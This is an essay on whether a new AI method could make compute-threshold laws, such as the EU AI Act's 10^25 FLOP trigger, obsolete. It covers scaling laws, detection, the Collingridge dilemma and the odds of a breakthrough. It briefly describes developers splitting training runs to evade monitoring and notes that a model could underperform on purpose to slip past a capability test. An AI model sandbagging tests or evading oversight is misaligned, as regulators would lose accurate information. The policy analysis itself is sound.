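# Could an unforeseen breakthrough make today's AI regulation obsolete?

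## How AI is built today and how laws define it

Several of the best-known laws on advanced artificial intelligence define which systems they cover by the amount of computation used in training. Under the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office, set reporting duties for models above 10^26. These thresholds suit current methods of building AI, in which larger training runs have usually produced more capable models. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that nearly every major regulation of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) relies on this link between training computation and capability. A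 conceptual breakthrough, meaning a new idea about how to build AI that changes what developers need to reach a given capability, could therefore leave these laws relying on the wrong measure. How much it would affect a law depends on which parts of that law are based on current methods.

### From raw data to a working product

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which are very large collections of numbers called parameters or weights. These are arranged in layers that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A training program sets the weights instead of a person writing them by hand. It feeds the network examples, compares the network's output with the target, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, many billions of times. Most leading models use an arrangement of layers called the transformer, which lets the network rely more on the parts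 of the input that matter for the task.

Training begins with pretraining, usually the largest stage, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a "base model" that has absorbed a lot of information but that developers have not yet adapted for any particular use.

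Developers then shape the model through post-training. In fine-tuning, they continue training it on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as radiological images for a medical model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training program rewards good attempts and penalises bad ones. The reward may come from human preferences or from an automatic check of whether a sum is right or a piece of code runs. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, traces the present wave of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks to OpenAI's model o1, which was trained this way on mathematics and coding problems. Other laboratories followed and widened the range of tasks.

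Developers then build a product, or system, around the model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines GPT-5 and other models with a chat interface, web access and filters. Extra software, known as scaffolding, can let a model plan, use tools and pursue a goal over many steps. The result is called an agent. The distinction between models and systems matters because some laws refer to one, while some risks arise from the other.

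Finally, people use the system, and each use takes computation too. Engineers call this stage inference. Newer "reasoning" models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they use more inference compute on hard questions than earlier models did, and often answer them better. A single training run uses far more compute than a single answer, but popular services give billions of answers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, judged that inference already accounted for most AI compute.

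### Where the training compute goes

For years, pretraining used almost all the compute that went into training a model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimated that developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training before reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The gap was even larger for one Chinese developer's model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) listed 2,664,000 chip-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 for post-training, about 0.2% of the pretraining figure.

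The balance has since shifted a long way toward post-training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning for its early reasoning model R1-Zero, or 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute, and that such compute rose more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and its successor o3. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) describes a post-training budget above 10% of the pretraining cost. *Introducing Composer 1.5*, from the coding company Cursor, states that post-training used more compute than the pretraining of the model Cursor started from.

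These figures come from the developers themselves and cover quite different models, so they do not form a single trend. Pretraining still took most of the chip-hours for *Olmo 3* (2025), whose developers publish nearly everything about how it was built. But the shift toward reinforcement learning may well hold at larger scale. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted curves to training runs and extrapolated from them. It found that extra pretraining helped more when the total budget was small, but that the best share for reinforcement learning rose as the budget grew.

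It is also unclear what "training compute" includes. Developers often use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI has not settled whether the smaller model's total should then include the compute used to train the larger one. Failed experiments raise a similar problem, since they can use more compute than the final run but are not counted in its total.

### What a FLOP is, and how many make 10^25

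A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train a model. It is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. The difference is like that between kilometres driven and kilometres per hour. The revoked US order used a total count for models and a speed for the computing clusters that might train them.

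Heim and Koessler (2024) give a worked example in *Training Compute Thresholds*. An Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Reaching 10^25 operations in a week would therefore take about 53,000 such chips running at full speed, which real training runs never sustain. Eight billion people each doing one calculation per second without stopping would need about 40 million years to reach the same total.

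DeepSeek-V3 is a more practical yardstick for the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates that its training took 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, a little under a third of that amount. The developers pretrained it in less than two months on 2,048 chips, so the same cluster would have needed roughly half a year to reach 10^25. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation for a 10^25 FLOP run would cost about $7 million, assuming a rental price they admit is optimistic. Scaling up DeepSeek's reported cost of $5.6 million for its smaller run gives a figure closer to $20 million. Neither estimate includes salaries or experiments.

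Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, fifty times the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It also finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

### Scaling laws, and why lawmakers turned to compute

Developers would not have spent on this scale without some idea of what they would get. Scaling laws gave them one. They are regularities that researchers found by training many models of different sizes and measuring each one's loss, a score for how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Loss falls along a smooth curve as compute grows, and the curve usually has the form

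loss = E + a / C^b

where C is training compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are constants fitted to the experiments. In words: each tenfold increase in compute cuts the part of the error above the floor by the same proportion. The gains keep coming, at an ever higher price.

The curve assumes that developers divide compute sensibly between a bigger model and more data. One common rule of thumb is to use about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Another is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token. By these rules, a training run of 10^25 operations suits a model of roughly 290 billion parameters trained on 5.8 trillion tokens. A developer, or an official who has the plans, can do this calculation before training starts.

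These scaling curves describe observed trends, not laws of nature. Caputo observes that loss tracks practical ability reasonably well, though models have sometimes shown abilities that nobody predicted. The best-established curves also cover only pretraining. For reinforcement learning, Khatri and colleagues found an S-shaped curve that flattens out at a ceiling, which depends on the training recipe. Computing the model's final layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% of test problems solved. They could forecast a run of 100,000 chip-hours from its early part, which suggests that this stage is becoming predictable too, provided the recipe stays fixed.

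Compute appeals to legislators because, if ability follows compute, it gives them early warning of how capable a model will be. It is also much easier to monitor and control than the other ingredients of AI, because chips are physical objects, while data and algorithms are information that anyone can copy. Sastry and colleagues list four useful properties: large training runs are detectable, because they need thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power; suppliers can refuse to sell chips to a given buyer; officials can count chips and the operations they perform; and a handful of companies dominate key steps in making them. Heim and Koessler add that a cloud provider can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model, and that a high threshold spares small firms, since only rich ones can afford to cross it.

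### The parts of a rule

A rule about AI has a trigger, a duty and some means of enforcement. The trigger is the condition that brings a model, system or company under the rule. The duty is what the developer must then do. Enforcement covers how an authority learns of a breach and what it can do about it. The European triggers include the 10^25 figure, and the duties include notifying the European Commission, testing the model, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping the model secure.

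A law can rely on compute at any of these points. Sastry and colleagues note that before the 2023 order, the US government typically learned of a new advanced model when its developer announced it to the public. The remedies they examine include reports from cloud providers and an international register of AI chips, which would help governments find out about AI development but wouldn't define who is covered. Even if a law dropped its compute threshold, inspectors could still depend on large data centres to know where to look.

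Triggers are nearly always proxies. Lawmakers care about the risk of serious harm, which can't be measured from the model alone because it depends not only on what the model can do but also on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. So they choose something observable that tends to accompany the risk. According to Heim and Koessler, compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Each correlation is loose, and they call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. They advise using it as a first filter to decide whom to examine, then using closer tests of the model to decide what safeguards it needs. Better proxies tend to be slower and more expensive to measure, and some are unavailable until training is over.

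Rules use different proxies, and the choice of proxy affects how much a new discovery could upset them. A method-based rule refers to how developers build the AI. The 10^25 threshold is one example, since it assumes a training run whose operations someone can count. A capability-based rule refers to what the AI can do, however it was built. The AI Act contains this kind of rule too, since a model also qualifies if evaluations, or tests, show "high impact capabilities". An entity-based rule covers a company because of its size, spending or activity. Europe's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, comes close to this. Once a platform averages 45 million monthly users in the Union, its operator must assess the systemic risks of the service, whatever software it uses.

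### Four ways to become obsolete

People can mean different things when they call a law obsolete, and a discovery might make a law obsolete in one sense but not in others.

Of the ways regulation could become obsolete, safety researchers worry most about *missed systems*, where dangerous AI falls outside the trigger. If a new method reached today's frontier abilities with a hundredth of the compute, a developer could build such a model with well under 10^25 floating-point operations and owe the Commission none of the duties tied to that threshold.

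The opposite failure is *needless coverage*, where the trigger catches systems that pose little danger. This can happen without any breakthrough, as computation gets cheaper and ordinary firms cross a threshold that legislators meant for giant ones. The usual response is to raise the threshold, but if methods are improving at the same time, more dangerous systems will fall below it.

A law may also contain *empty duties*, obligations that refer to something that no longer exists. If developers built systems that keep learning while in use, a duty to test the finished model before release would have no finished model to apply to. Milder cases already exist. Caputo points out that the AI Act refers to "models", which was reasonable when legislators drafted it, but that more of the risk may now come from systems and agents.

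The last possibility is *lost detection*, where the trigger still picks out the right systems and the duties still make sense, but the authorities can no longer tell who is breaking them. Inspectors who look for big data centres will miss developers who don't need them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how techniques for spreading training across several sites, and cheap methods of copying a stronger model's skills into a weaker one, have made many projects less dependent on large, centralised computing facilities.

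## The argument that a discovery could overtake the rules

The case for expecting AI law to become obsolete has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Present rules pick out the AI they cover, and often what its developers must do, by features of how developers build AI today.
2. Those features track danger only while the methods last.
3. Methods can change without warning.
4. Law changes slowly.
5. So the rules may fail for a time, and may do so just as the risk is rising.

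Whether present rules rely on features of present methods is a legal question, which anyone can check by reading the statutes. Whether those features track danger, and whether methods can change without warning, are empirical questions about AI. The speed of law is partly a legal question, because a statute sets who may change a threshold and by what procedure, but how quickly officials use that power is an empirical one. The conclusion also relies on the seldom-stated assumption that a discovery that made the rules obsolete would also make AI more dangerous. That is plausible, because a method that gave more ability for less compute would do both, but a new method might also be easier to control.

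### The grounds for the premises

Even supporters of compute thresholds accept that such thresholds depend on current methods. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), from the Institute for Law & AI, recommends that lawmakers use training compute thresholds but warns that technological change could undermine them.

In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) calls the assumption that AI ability depends on huge, trackable computing clusters the "Big Compute" paradigm. The expense also happens to help regulators, since companies that have spent so much on a model have commercial reasons not to give it away. Kembery draws a comparison with nuclear weapons, which would be far harder to control if they were easier to make. The paper opens with a remark by the physicist Emilio Segrè that all the planning behind the atomic bomb would have come to nothing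 if a few nuclear cross sections, which measure how readily nuclei react, had differed by a factor of two.

Caputo's argument is about pretraining. While progress came mainly from ever larger pretraining runs, regulation could be fairly light, focusing on a few rich companies and leaving users alone. If progress now comes from elsewhere, regulators lose that target. Caputo wants them to preserve the advantages of this approach through more transparency from developers, more expertise in government, and monitoring of other inputs such as data, inference compute and new algorithms.

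Leicht makes the fullest case that methods can change without warning in *A Moving Target*, an essay published in July 2025, the day after the US Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. He argues that the decisive parts of any major AI law depend on a "snapshot" of technical trends. In his own snapshot, developers were moving toward agents trained with extensive reinforcement learning and run with large amounts of inference compute. If that was right, lawmakers needed a definition of a powerful system that did not depend on pretraining, and perhaps rules on how companies buy data about how people do their jobs. But if developers went back to relying on pretraining, those measures would not suit even other transformer models.

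Leicht also thinks nobody can tell in time whether a snapshot of the technology will stay accurate. Investment in chips is a poor guide, because the same chips serve almost any method, and nobody could have predicted reasoning models from public information about who owned the chips. Research papers are not much better. The transformer took a long time to develop, but outsiders learn of some advances only when a developer has already built them into a product. The effects of AI on jobs, growth or safety are easier to measure, but they appear after the change, and Leicht thinks a new method could raise capabilities almost overnight.

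Scholars call law's slowness relative to technology the "pacing problem". *Radical Optionality*, a 2026 paper by Winter and Bullock for the Institute for Law & AI, treats it as a central difficulty in regulating AI that could transform society. Leicht's example is the EU's AI Act. Its drafters first aimed mainly at deployed systems, such as software for a particular use. When general-purpose models became the centre of attention, the drafters added compute thresholds and duties that apply before release. Developers next turned to inference compute and to releasing models in frequent small steps, which fitted those additions badly. This history shows lawmakers repeatedly targeting methods that had since changed. It is weaker evidence that law can't keep up, because the EU made the latest adjustment through a Code of Practice, which explains how developers can comply, without having to reopen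 the Act.

### Weak, middle and strong versions

People who say that a discovery would make AI law obsolete may be predicting quite different amounts of damage.

In the weak version of the argument, only the rules' numerical thresholds need revising. LawAI took this view in comments to a California working group on frontier models, arguing that lawmakers have to set some threshold, that any threshold "will inevitably become obsolete", and that definitions should therefore be quick and easy to update. LawAI still preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer. Ordinary progress, without a breakthrough, is enough to make this version true, and hardly anyone in the debate disputes it.

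The middle version of the argument is that legislators must abandon compute thresholds altogether, because no amount of training compute would separate dangerous models from harmless ones. Dean Ball, an analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation who was the main staff writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, argued for something close to this in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, in autumn 2024. His main reason was that cheaper compute forces legislators to raise a threshold, while better methods let capable models fall below it. Ball thought thresholds were a reasonable temporary way to make the largest companies talk to the government, but not a basis for lasting rules.

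In the strong version of the argument, a discovery makes it unclear what the law should regulate, because there is no finished model, no moment of release or no identifiable developer. Leicht comes close to this when he says he does not know whether to regulate models, systems or laboratories, or whether to set rules in advance or rely on incentives afterwards.

The arrival of reasoning models in September 2024 is the best test so far. California's legislature had just passed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models with a threshold of 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost. The governor vetoed it that month. Ball judged that OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, would probably have fallen outside the bill, and concluded that it was becoming outdated before it could become law. Leicht agreed the following summer that frontier models would have been hard to classify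 under it. But xAI then trained Grok 4, also a reasoning model, with about five times the bill's threshold for operations, by Epoch AI's estimate. So the threshold would probably have missed the first reasoning models and caught at least one of their successors. That fits the weak version of the argument well and the middle version partly, but it gives the strong version little support, since the same companies were still training identifiable models in large data centres.

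### Four types of breakthrough

Which version comes true depends on the discovery. Four types of discovery matter most for the law, and a single discovery could belong to more than one.

A type (a) breakthrough gives the same ability with much less compute. Ball points out that GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters when it appeared in March 2023, and that models with 8 billion matched it on key benchmarks 18 months later. The comparison exaggerates the drop in compute, because training compute depends on the amount of text as well as the size of the model, and developers can train a small model on far more text. That drop also came from steady refinement, whereas a breakthrough would bring a similar one all at once, before anyone had time to lower the threshold.

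Type (b) moves the source of a model's ability from training to use, as reasoning models already partly do. The compute they use while answering does not count toward a training threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), in a paper that favours regulating companies instead of models, observed that scaffolding also adds to ability. Two customers with the same model could then have tools of very different power, depending on how much they spent running it.

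Type (c) produces systems that keep learning. In a December 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ball imagined an AI that could take digital control of an unfamiliar construction machine and work out how to drive it by trial and error. Developers might achieve this by enlarging the context window, the amount of material a model can take into account at once, to perhaps 50 million tokens. In that case the weights would stay fixed and, he thought, governance would not need to change much. Or they might find an algorithm that lets a model update its own weights as it works, which he said would pose "a whole different set of risks". Copies of such a model would grow more different from one another after release, and a test of the original would become less and less informative about any of them.

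A type (d) breakthrough would remove the need for specialised chips or large laboratories. The nearest existing development is decentralised training, in which developers spread one training run over several data centres. Ball was concerned with proposals that data centres identify any customer who buys enough compute to train a large model. A developer could avoid this check by dividing the run among three or four providers and staying under the limit at each. The total compute would not change, so any duties that applied above 10^26 operations would still apply, but officials would find it harder to know that the run had passed that threshold. Ball thought it unlikely that anyone would ever train a frontier model on many home computers, because the machines must exchange constantly changing weights and even the speed of light causes delays. A full type (d) breakthrough would have to solve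 or avoid that problem.

A large enough saving of type (a) also amounts to type (d). In Heim and Koessler's example, a training run of 10^25 operations takes about 53,000 chips working at full speed for a week. A method a thousand times as efficient would need about 53 chips, which a small company could rent without attracting attention.

### Wait, regulate differently, or regulate early

People who accept most of the premises still disagree about what to do.

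Ball mostly favors waiting. "Regulation invites path dependency," he told 80,000 Hours, meaning that early rules shape an industry in ways that are hard to undo. He gives the example of open-source AI models, which anyone can download and run. They might protect society against a few enormously powerful companies, or they might prove a terrible idea, and a premature law could settle the matter before anyone knows which. He would take small steps now and leave ambitious ones for later. Being 60 or 70% confident in a picture of the future is enough for him to invest his own money, but not to impose policies on everyone else.

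Ball makes an exception for threats that people already understand. It is close to mathematically certain that quantum computers could break today's encryption, so it made sense for the US government to set standards for stronger codes in advance. He puts defences against biological and cyber attacks in a similar class, though those problems are less clear-cut. The argument from obsolescence doesn't apply to these measures either, since monitoring for new diseases, for example, helps regardless of how the AI that designed a pathogen works.

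Ball's own record shows how difficult waiting can be. He opposed SB 1047, but about a month after its final amendments, o1-preview appeared and convinced him that the capabilities in question were much closer. He went on to support SB 53, a later and narrower California bill, although it kept the compute threshold he disliked. o1-preview had made a law look more necessary, even as it made that threshold look worse. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, put the case against waiting: governments may act too late, early rules give them practice in applying and correcting them, and the situation may never be stable enough for a clear moment to act.

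A second group would rely less on technical definitions. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends that lawmakers target uses and impacts instead of technical specifications and use technical proxies sparingly. Leicht supports rules that suit any method, such as whistleblower protection, reporting duties and outside testing, but doubts that they can deal with the largest risks. Even liability, which looks general, is much easier to apply to ordinary products than to agents whose actions are hard to trace to any one person.

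Governments could also pass a law now that takes effect only when AI reaches a stated level. Clark's summary of Winter and Bullock's proposals in *Import AI 456* (2026) includes such "if-then" commitments, along with definitions that can evolve. Leicht sees two obstacles. If the condition is vague, nobody knows when the law applies, but if it is a precise test, developers can train a model for the test or have it underperform on purpose. Politicians also get little credit for a law that does nothing for years. He concludes that governments do not know enough for comprehensive regulation, though he opposed the moratorium because they might need to act at short notice.

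People who favor acting early worry that some discoveries could not be undone. In *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016), the legal scholar Edward Parson gives a biological example. Once gene-editing kits cost about $200 and thousands of hobbyists own them, a government can only accept the consequences, so if it wants control it has to step in during research. A type (d) breakthrough in AI would leave governments in much the same position.

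Governments can act early and leave the details until later. Winter and Bullock want them to acquire tools and expertise before a crisis, with the aim of "preserving democratic governments' ability to make good decisions", as quoted by Clark. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) make 23 "low-regret" recommendations, meaning steps worth taking even if events turn out differently. They were responding to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. If the signatories are right that their companies are close to fully automating that research, new methods may come faster, and waiting until the methods settle looks less attractive.

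### Does the Collingridge dilemma favour waiting?

The disagreement about timing is much older than AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave it its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know about them and can still change the technology, and that both are seldom true at once. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, quotes the central passage. In the early stages, when control is possible, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". In another passage, reproduced by the technology policy blog Technology Liberation Front (2018), Collingridge explains that this is because the technology has by then become "so much part of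 the whole economics and social fabric".

Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the problems with air pollution or leaded petrol. Decades later the problems were obvious, but by then whole economies depended on cars.

The dilemma alone is no reason to wait, because regulators who wait learn more about a technology but find it harder to change once it is entrenched. Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at little expense. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that writers often cite his dilemma without engaging with the rest of his work, which includes advice to keep several technical options open and avoid depending on any one.

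Ball's point about path dependency still matters, because laws can become entrenched just as technologies can. By Collingridge's own test, though, that is a reason to choose rules that are easy to reverse. A duty to report large training runs costs little, and a government can drop it. A licensing system is harder to drop because it creates officials, consultants and licence holders who all have an interest in keeping it. Waiting is better only where the available rules would be harder to correct than the unregulated technology.

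The technology may already be hard to correct. Genus and Stirling list the signs Collingridge used to recognise inflexible technologies: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and reliance on specialised infrastructure. He was describing nuclear power and the space shuttle, but frontier AI data centres fit the description closely. Much the same features make training compute easy to monitor, and they give data centre owners good reason to resist changes.

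In Collingridge's sequence, knowledge about a technology grows as it spreads. A breakthrough would complicate this, because a new method could make much of that knowledge outdated while leaving the companies, investors and users in place. Governments would then face a technology that was both poorly understood and deeply entrenched, and they would have gained less than they expected from years of waiting for clarity.

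Croy objects to Collingridge's solution on the grounds that ease of correction costs money, and that someone who can't predict anything also can't tell how much to spend on it. If ignorance were complete, one might as well choose at random. Croy thinks people can make some reliable predictions about most technologies, and that seems true of AI. Nobody knows which discovery will come next, but people can already work out that a method of type (c) would undermine tests done before release and that a method of type (d) would undermine the monitoring of data centres.

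Parson compared the dilemma with about forty years of experience in regulating risk and found it real but less disabling than in its strongest versions. Regulators did well with new technologies that caused familiar kinds of harm. For example, they could limit known pollutants from a new engine without understanding the engine. They also did well with nuclear power and aviation, where the risks were hard to calculate but a small number of competent organisations could build in several layers of protection. They had more trouble with what he calls weakly defined technologies, in which he includes artificial intelligence. In these cases, a single name covers many activities, and a poorly drawn legal boundary is easy to evade, as when advances in research got around bans on cloning and stem-cell work.

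AI has something in common with all of these. Some of its feared harms, such as cyberattacks, are familiar, which favours rules about outcomes. But AI emits nothing like a pollutant, which an inspector can measure regardless of how it was produced. Training compute has been the nearest substitute. The comparison with nuclear power and aviation is also reasonable as long as only a few companies can build the most capable models, but a type (d) breakthrough would invalidate it.

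When waiting could cause serious harm, Parson recommends that regulators act on weaker knowledge than they normally require, using controls they can tighten, loosen or redirect as they learn more. He would also let technically expert bodies decide part of what the law covers. He accepts that this would move some power from elected legislatures to experts and raise questions of accountability and democratic legitimacy.

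## How likely an unforeseen breakthrough is

The argument for obsolescence holds only if AI methods can change without warning. The last fifteen years provide some evidence of how often AI research changes direction and how much notice people get when it does.

### What happened in 2012, 2017 and 2024

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, later known as AlexNet, in an annual contest to identify the objects in photographs. Its five best guesses missed the right answer for about 15% of the pictures, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Little of the design was new. Researchers had trained neural networks by the same basic procedure since the 1980s, and Yann LeCun had used a similar type of network to read handwritten digits by 1989. The Toronto team had far more labelled photographs than earlier researchers, two graphics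 chips to train on, and a few techniques that made many-layered networks easier to train. Hinton, LeCun and a few others had expected for decades that such networks would succeed, while most of the field worked on other methods. Opinion changed quickly after the contest, and within about two years nearly all the leading entries were neural networks.

Eight researchers, most of them at Google, published the transformer in June 2017 as a better way to translate between languages. Attention, the mechanism that lets a network rely on the relevant parts of its input, dated from 2014. The new idea was to remove the part of the network that read a sentence one word at a time, so that chips could process all the words at once. The researchers planned to try the design on images, sound and video, but did not mention a general-purpose assistant. OpenAI and Google built language models on the transformer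 within a year and a half. ChatGPT reached the public in November 2022, more than five years after the paper.

Reasoning models spread much faster. Google researchers had shown in 2022 that a language model solves more problems if it writes out its intermediate steps, and OpenAI published work on rewarding correct steps in 2023. Reporters had described a secret reasoning project at OpenAI months before o1-preview appeared in September 2024. But outsiders didn't know how much reinforcement learning on checkable problems would help. DeepSeek published a recipe for a comparable model four months later, in January 2025, and the other main developers soon had their own. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared trends on four measures of AI ability and found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three, apparently because of these models.

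In each case the main ideas had been public for years, and the surprise was how well they worked once somebody combined them at sufficient scale. Those ideas were of little use as a warning, because many other published ideas looked just as promising and came to nothing. The time to react has also shrunk. A legislature could have adapted to the transformer at its usual speed, but would have had only a few months to respond to reasoning models before several companies were selling them.

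These cases allow a very rough estimate of the odds. There were three changes in the fifteen years from 2012 to 2026, an average of one every five years. If such changes arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next five years is 1 − 1/e, or 63%. But none of the three made large-scale computing unnecessary. Deep learning and the transformer made large training runs worthwhile, and reasoning models moved some of the computation to later stages. No discovery in those fifteen years defeated compute thresholds altogether. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for events that have not happened yet, gives about a 24% chance of one in the next five. That figure depends as much on the formula's starting assumption as on the record, and a different list of breakthroughs would also change the 63% figure. Still, a new method of some kind seems considerably more likely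 than one that would make compute irrelevant.

### Rutherford and Szilard

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, warns against trusting experts who think a discovery is far off. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he gives an example from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a report of the speech in the next morning's newspaper. By the usual account, he thought of the nuclear chain reaction the same day while walking in London. If a neutron striking a nucleus could release two more, each of those could strike another nucleus, and so on.

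Russell's analogy rests on a single case, which is enough to show that a leading expert's confidence can't rule out an imminent discovery. One case can't show how often confident experts are wrong, especially since Russell chose it for its outcome. The physicists who correctly dismissed cold fusion in 1989 were just as confident as Rutherford.

The later history also matters for law, because although the idea came without warning, there were years of warning before the technology arrived. Szilard did not know which element would sustain a chain reaction, and he spent years testing the wrong ones. Chemists in Berlin discovered the splitting of uranium in December 1938, and the first reactor ran in December 1942, nine years after his walk.

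The gap between idea and use could be shorter in AI, closer to the four months of the reasoning models than to Szilard's nine years. Building a reactor required materials and factories that did not exist in 1933, but a developer with a new idea for training a model can test it within days on chips it already owns.

### A few large steps and many small ones

If AI improved only through small refinements, regulators could follow the trend and adjust their thresholds. Researchers have tried to measure how much of AI's progress came from such refinements and how much came from a few big changes.

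Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an earlier estimate that pretraining became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They measured compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute an old method needs than a new one to reach the same performance. They first removed modern components from a small transformer one at a time and recorded how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same score. Most changes gave a gain of less than 2. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a total gain of 21.7 over the older type of network, but the combined gain was only 7.9.

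That left most of the 22,000 unexplained, so they tested whether some gains grow with scale. They trained transformers of up to 29 million parameters alongside LSTMs, the networks that dominated language processing before 2017, and compared how each improved with more compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the curves to 2023 training budgets gave a gap of several hundred times. They also calculated the gain from a 2022 discovery that developers had been making models too large for the amount of training text.

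| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 budgets | The same in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to early transformer | 352× | 8.5 |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7× | 1.9 |
| Everything else included | 2.6× | 1.4 |
| Total | about 3,360× | 11.7 |

Two changes thus account for 88% of the progress, counted in doublings, and the transformer alone accounts for 72%. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress has been less smooth than the usual trend lines suggest, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of architecture.

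These figures rely on a long extrapolation from very small models, and a modest error in the slope of the LSTM curve would change them greatly. The total also falls short of the 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better training data, which the experiments did not test, and many small innovations that nobody has listed might each explain part of the gap. Either would reduce the large steps' share of the gains. The study covers progress only up to 2023, but it cites an estimate by Epoch AI researchers that reasoning models were worth another tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though they cost much more to run.

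Older evidence favours smooth progress. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) describes a 2013 survey by Katja Grace that covered several decades of chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. Algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as hardware to progress in these fields, and the improvements were mostly incremental, forming a fairly smooth curve. But Grace warned that people tend to study problems on which progress has been fast and easy to measure. Also, none of the fields she surveyed had gone through anything like the arrival of the transformer.

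The finding that large steps pay off mainly at large scale has mixed implications for the law. It makes a breakthrough harder to foresee, because an important idea may look unremarkable in a cheap experiment. It also makes the effect slower and easier to observe, because developers need big training runs to get the benefit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses this in a simple model. The usual assumption is that capability C equals the quality of the algorithms A multiplied by training compute T:

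C = A × T

In an extreme version of the scale-dependent alternative, better algorithms help only as far as there is compute to use them:

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose A and T both stand at 100 and a discovery raises A to 10,000. Capability rises a hundredfold at once under the first formula, but under the second it does not change until somebody buys more compute. If the second formula were roughly right, even a much better method would not let a small company match a large one, and a compute threshold would still identify the most capable models.

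But the same paper suggests that developers may have found methods that reward scale because they were scaling up and had little reason to look for others. If so, the record gives much less reassurance about what they would find if chips became scarce or a legal limit gave them a reason to use less computing power.

### Whether present methods are enough

Some prominent researchers think the field will need a different approach. LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025, argues that a system trained to predict text will not gain the understanding of the physical world, the lasting memory or the ability to plan that people and animals have. He left to found a company that builds "world models", which learn to predict how situations develop. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that language models imitate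 human writing and have no real goals. He expects success to come from systems that learn continually from the consequences of their actions.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies how AI might copy the brain's methods of learning, expects a larger change. In *Foom & Doom*, a pair of essays from June 2025, he argued that language models will level off before they become really dangerous and that a more brain-like method will replace them. He thinks that once such a method works at all, a small amount of further research could take it past human ability, with far less compute than frontier training uses today.

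If Sutton is right, rules that require a test before release are most at risk. LeCun's world models might still need large data centres, so compute thresholds could survive them. Only Byrnes predicts a method that would make those thresholds ineffective and its developers hard to find. The main evidence that such a method is possible is that the human brain runs on so little power.

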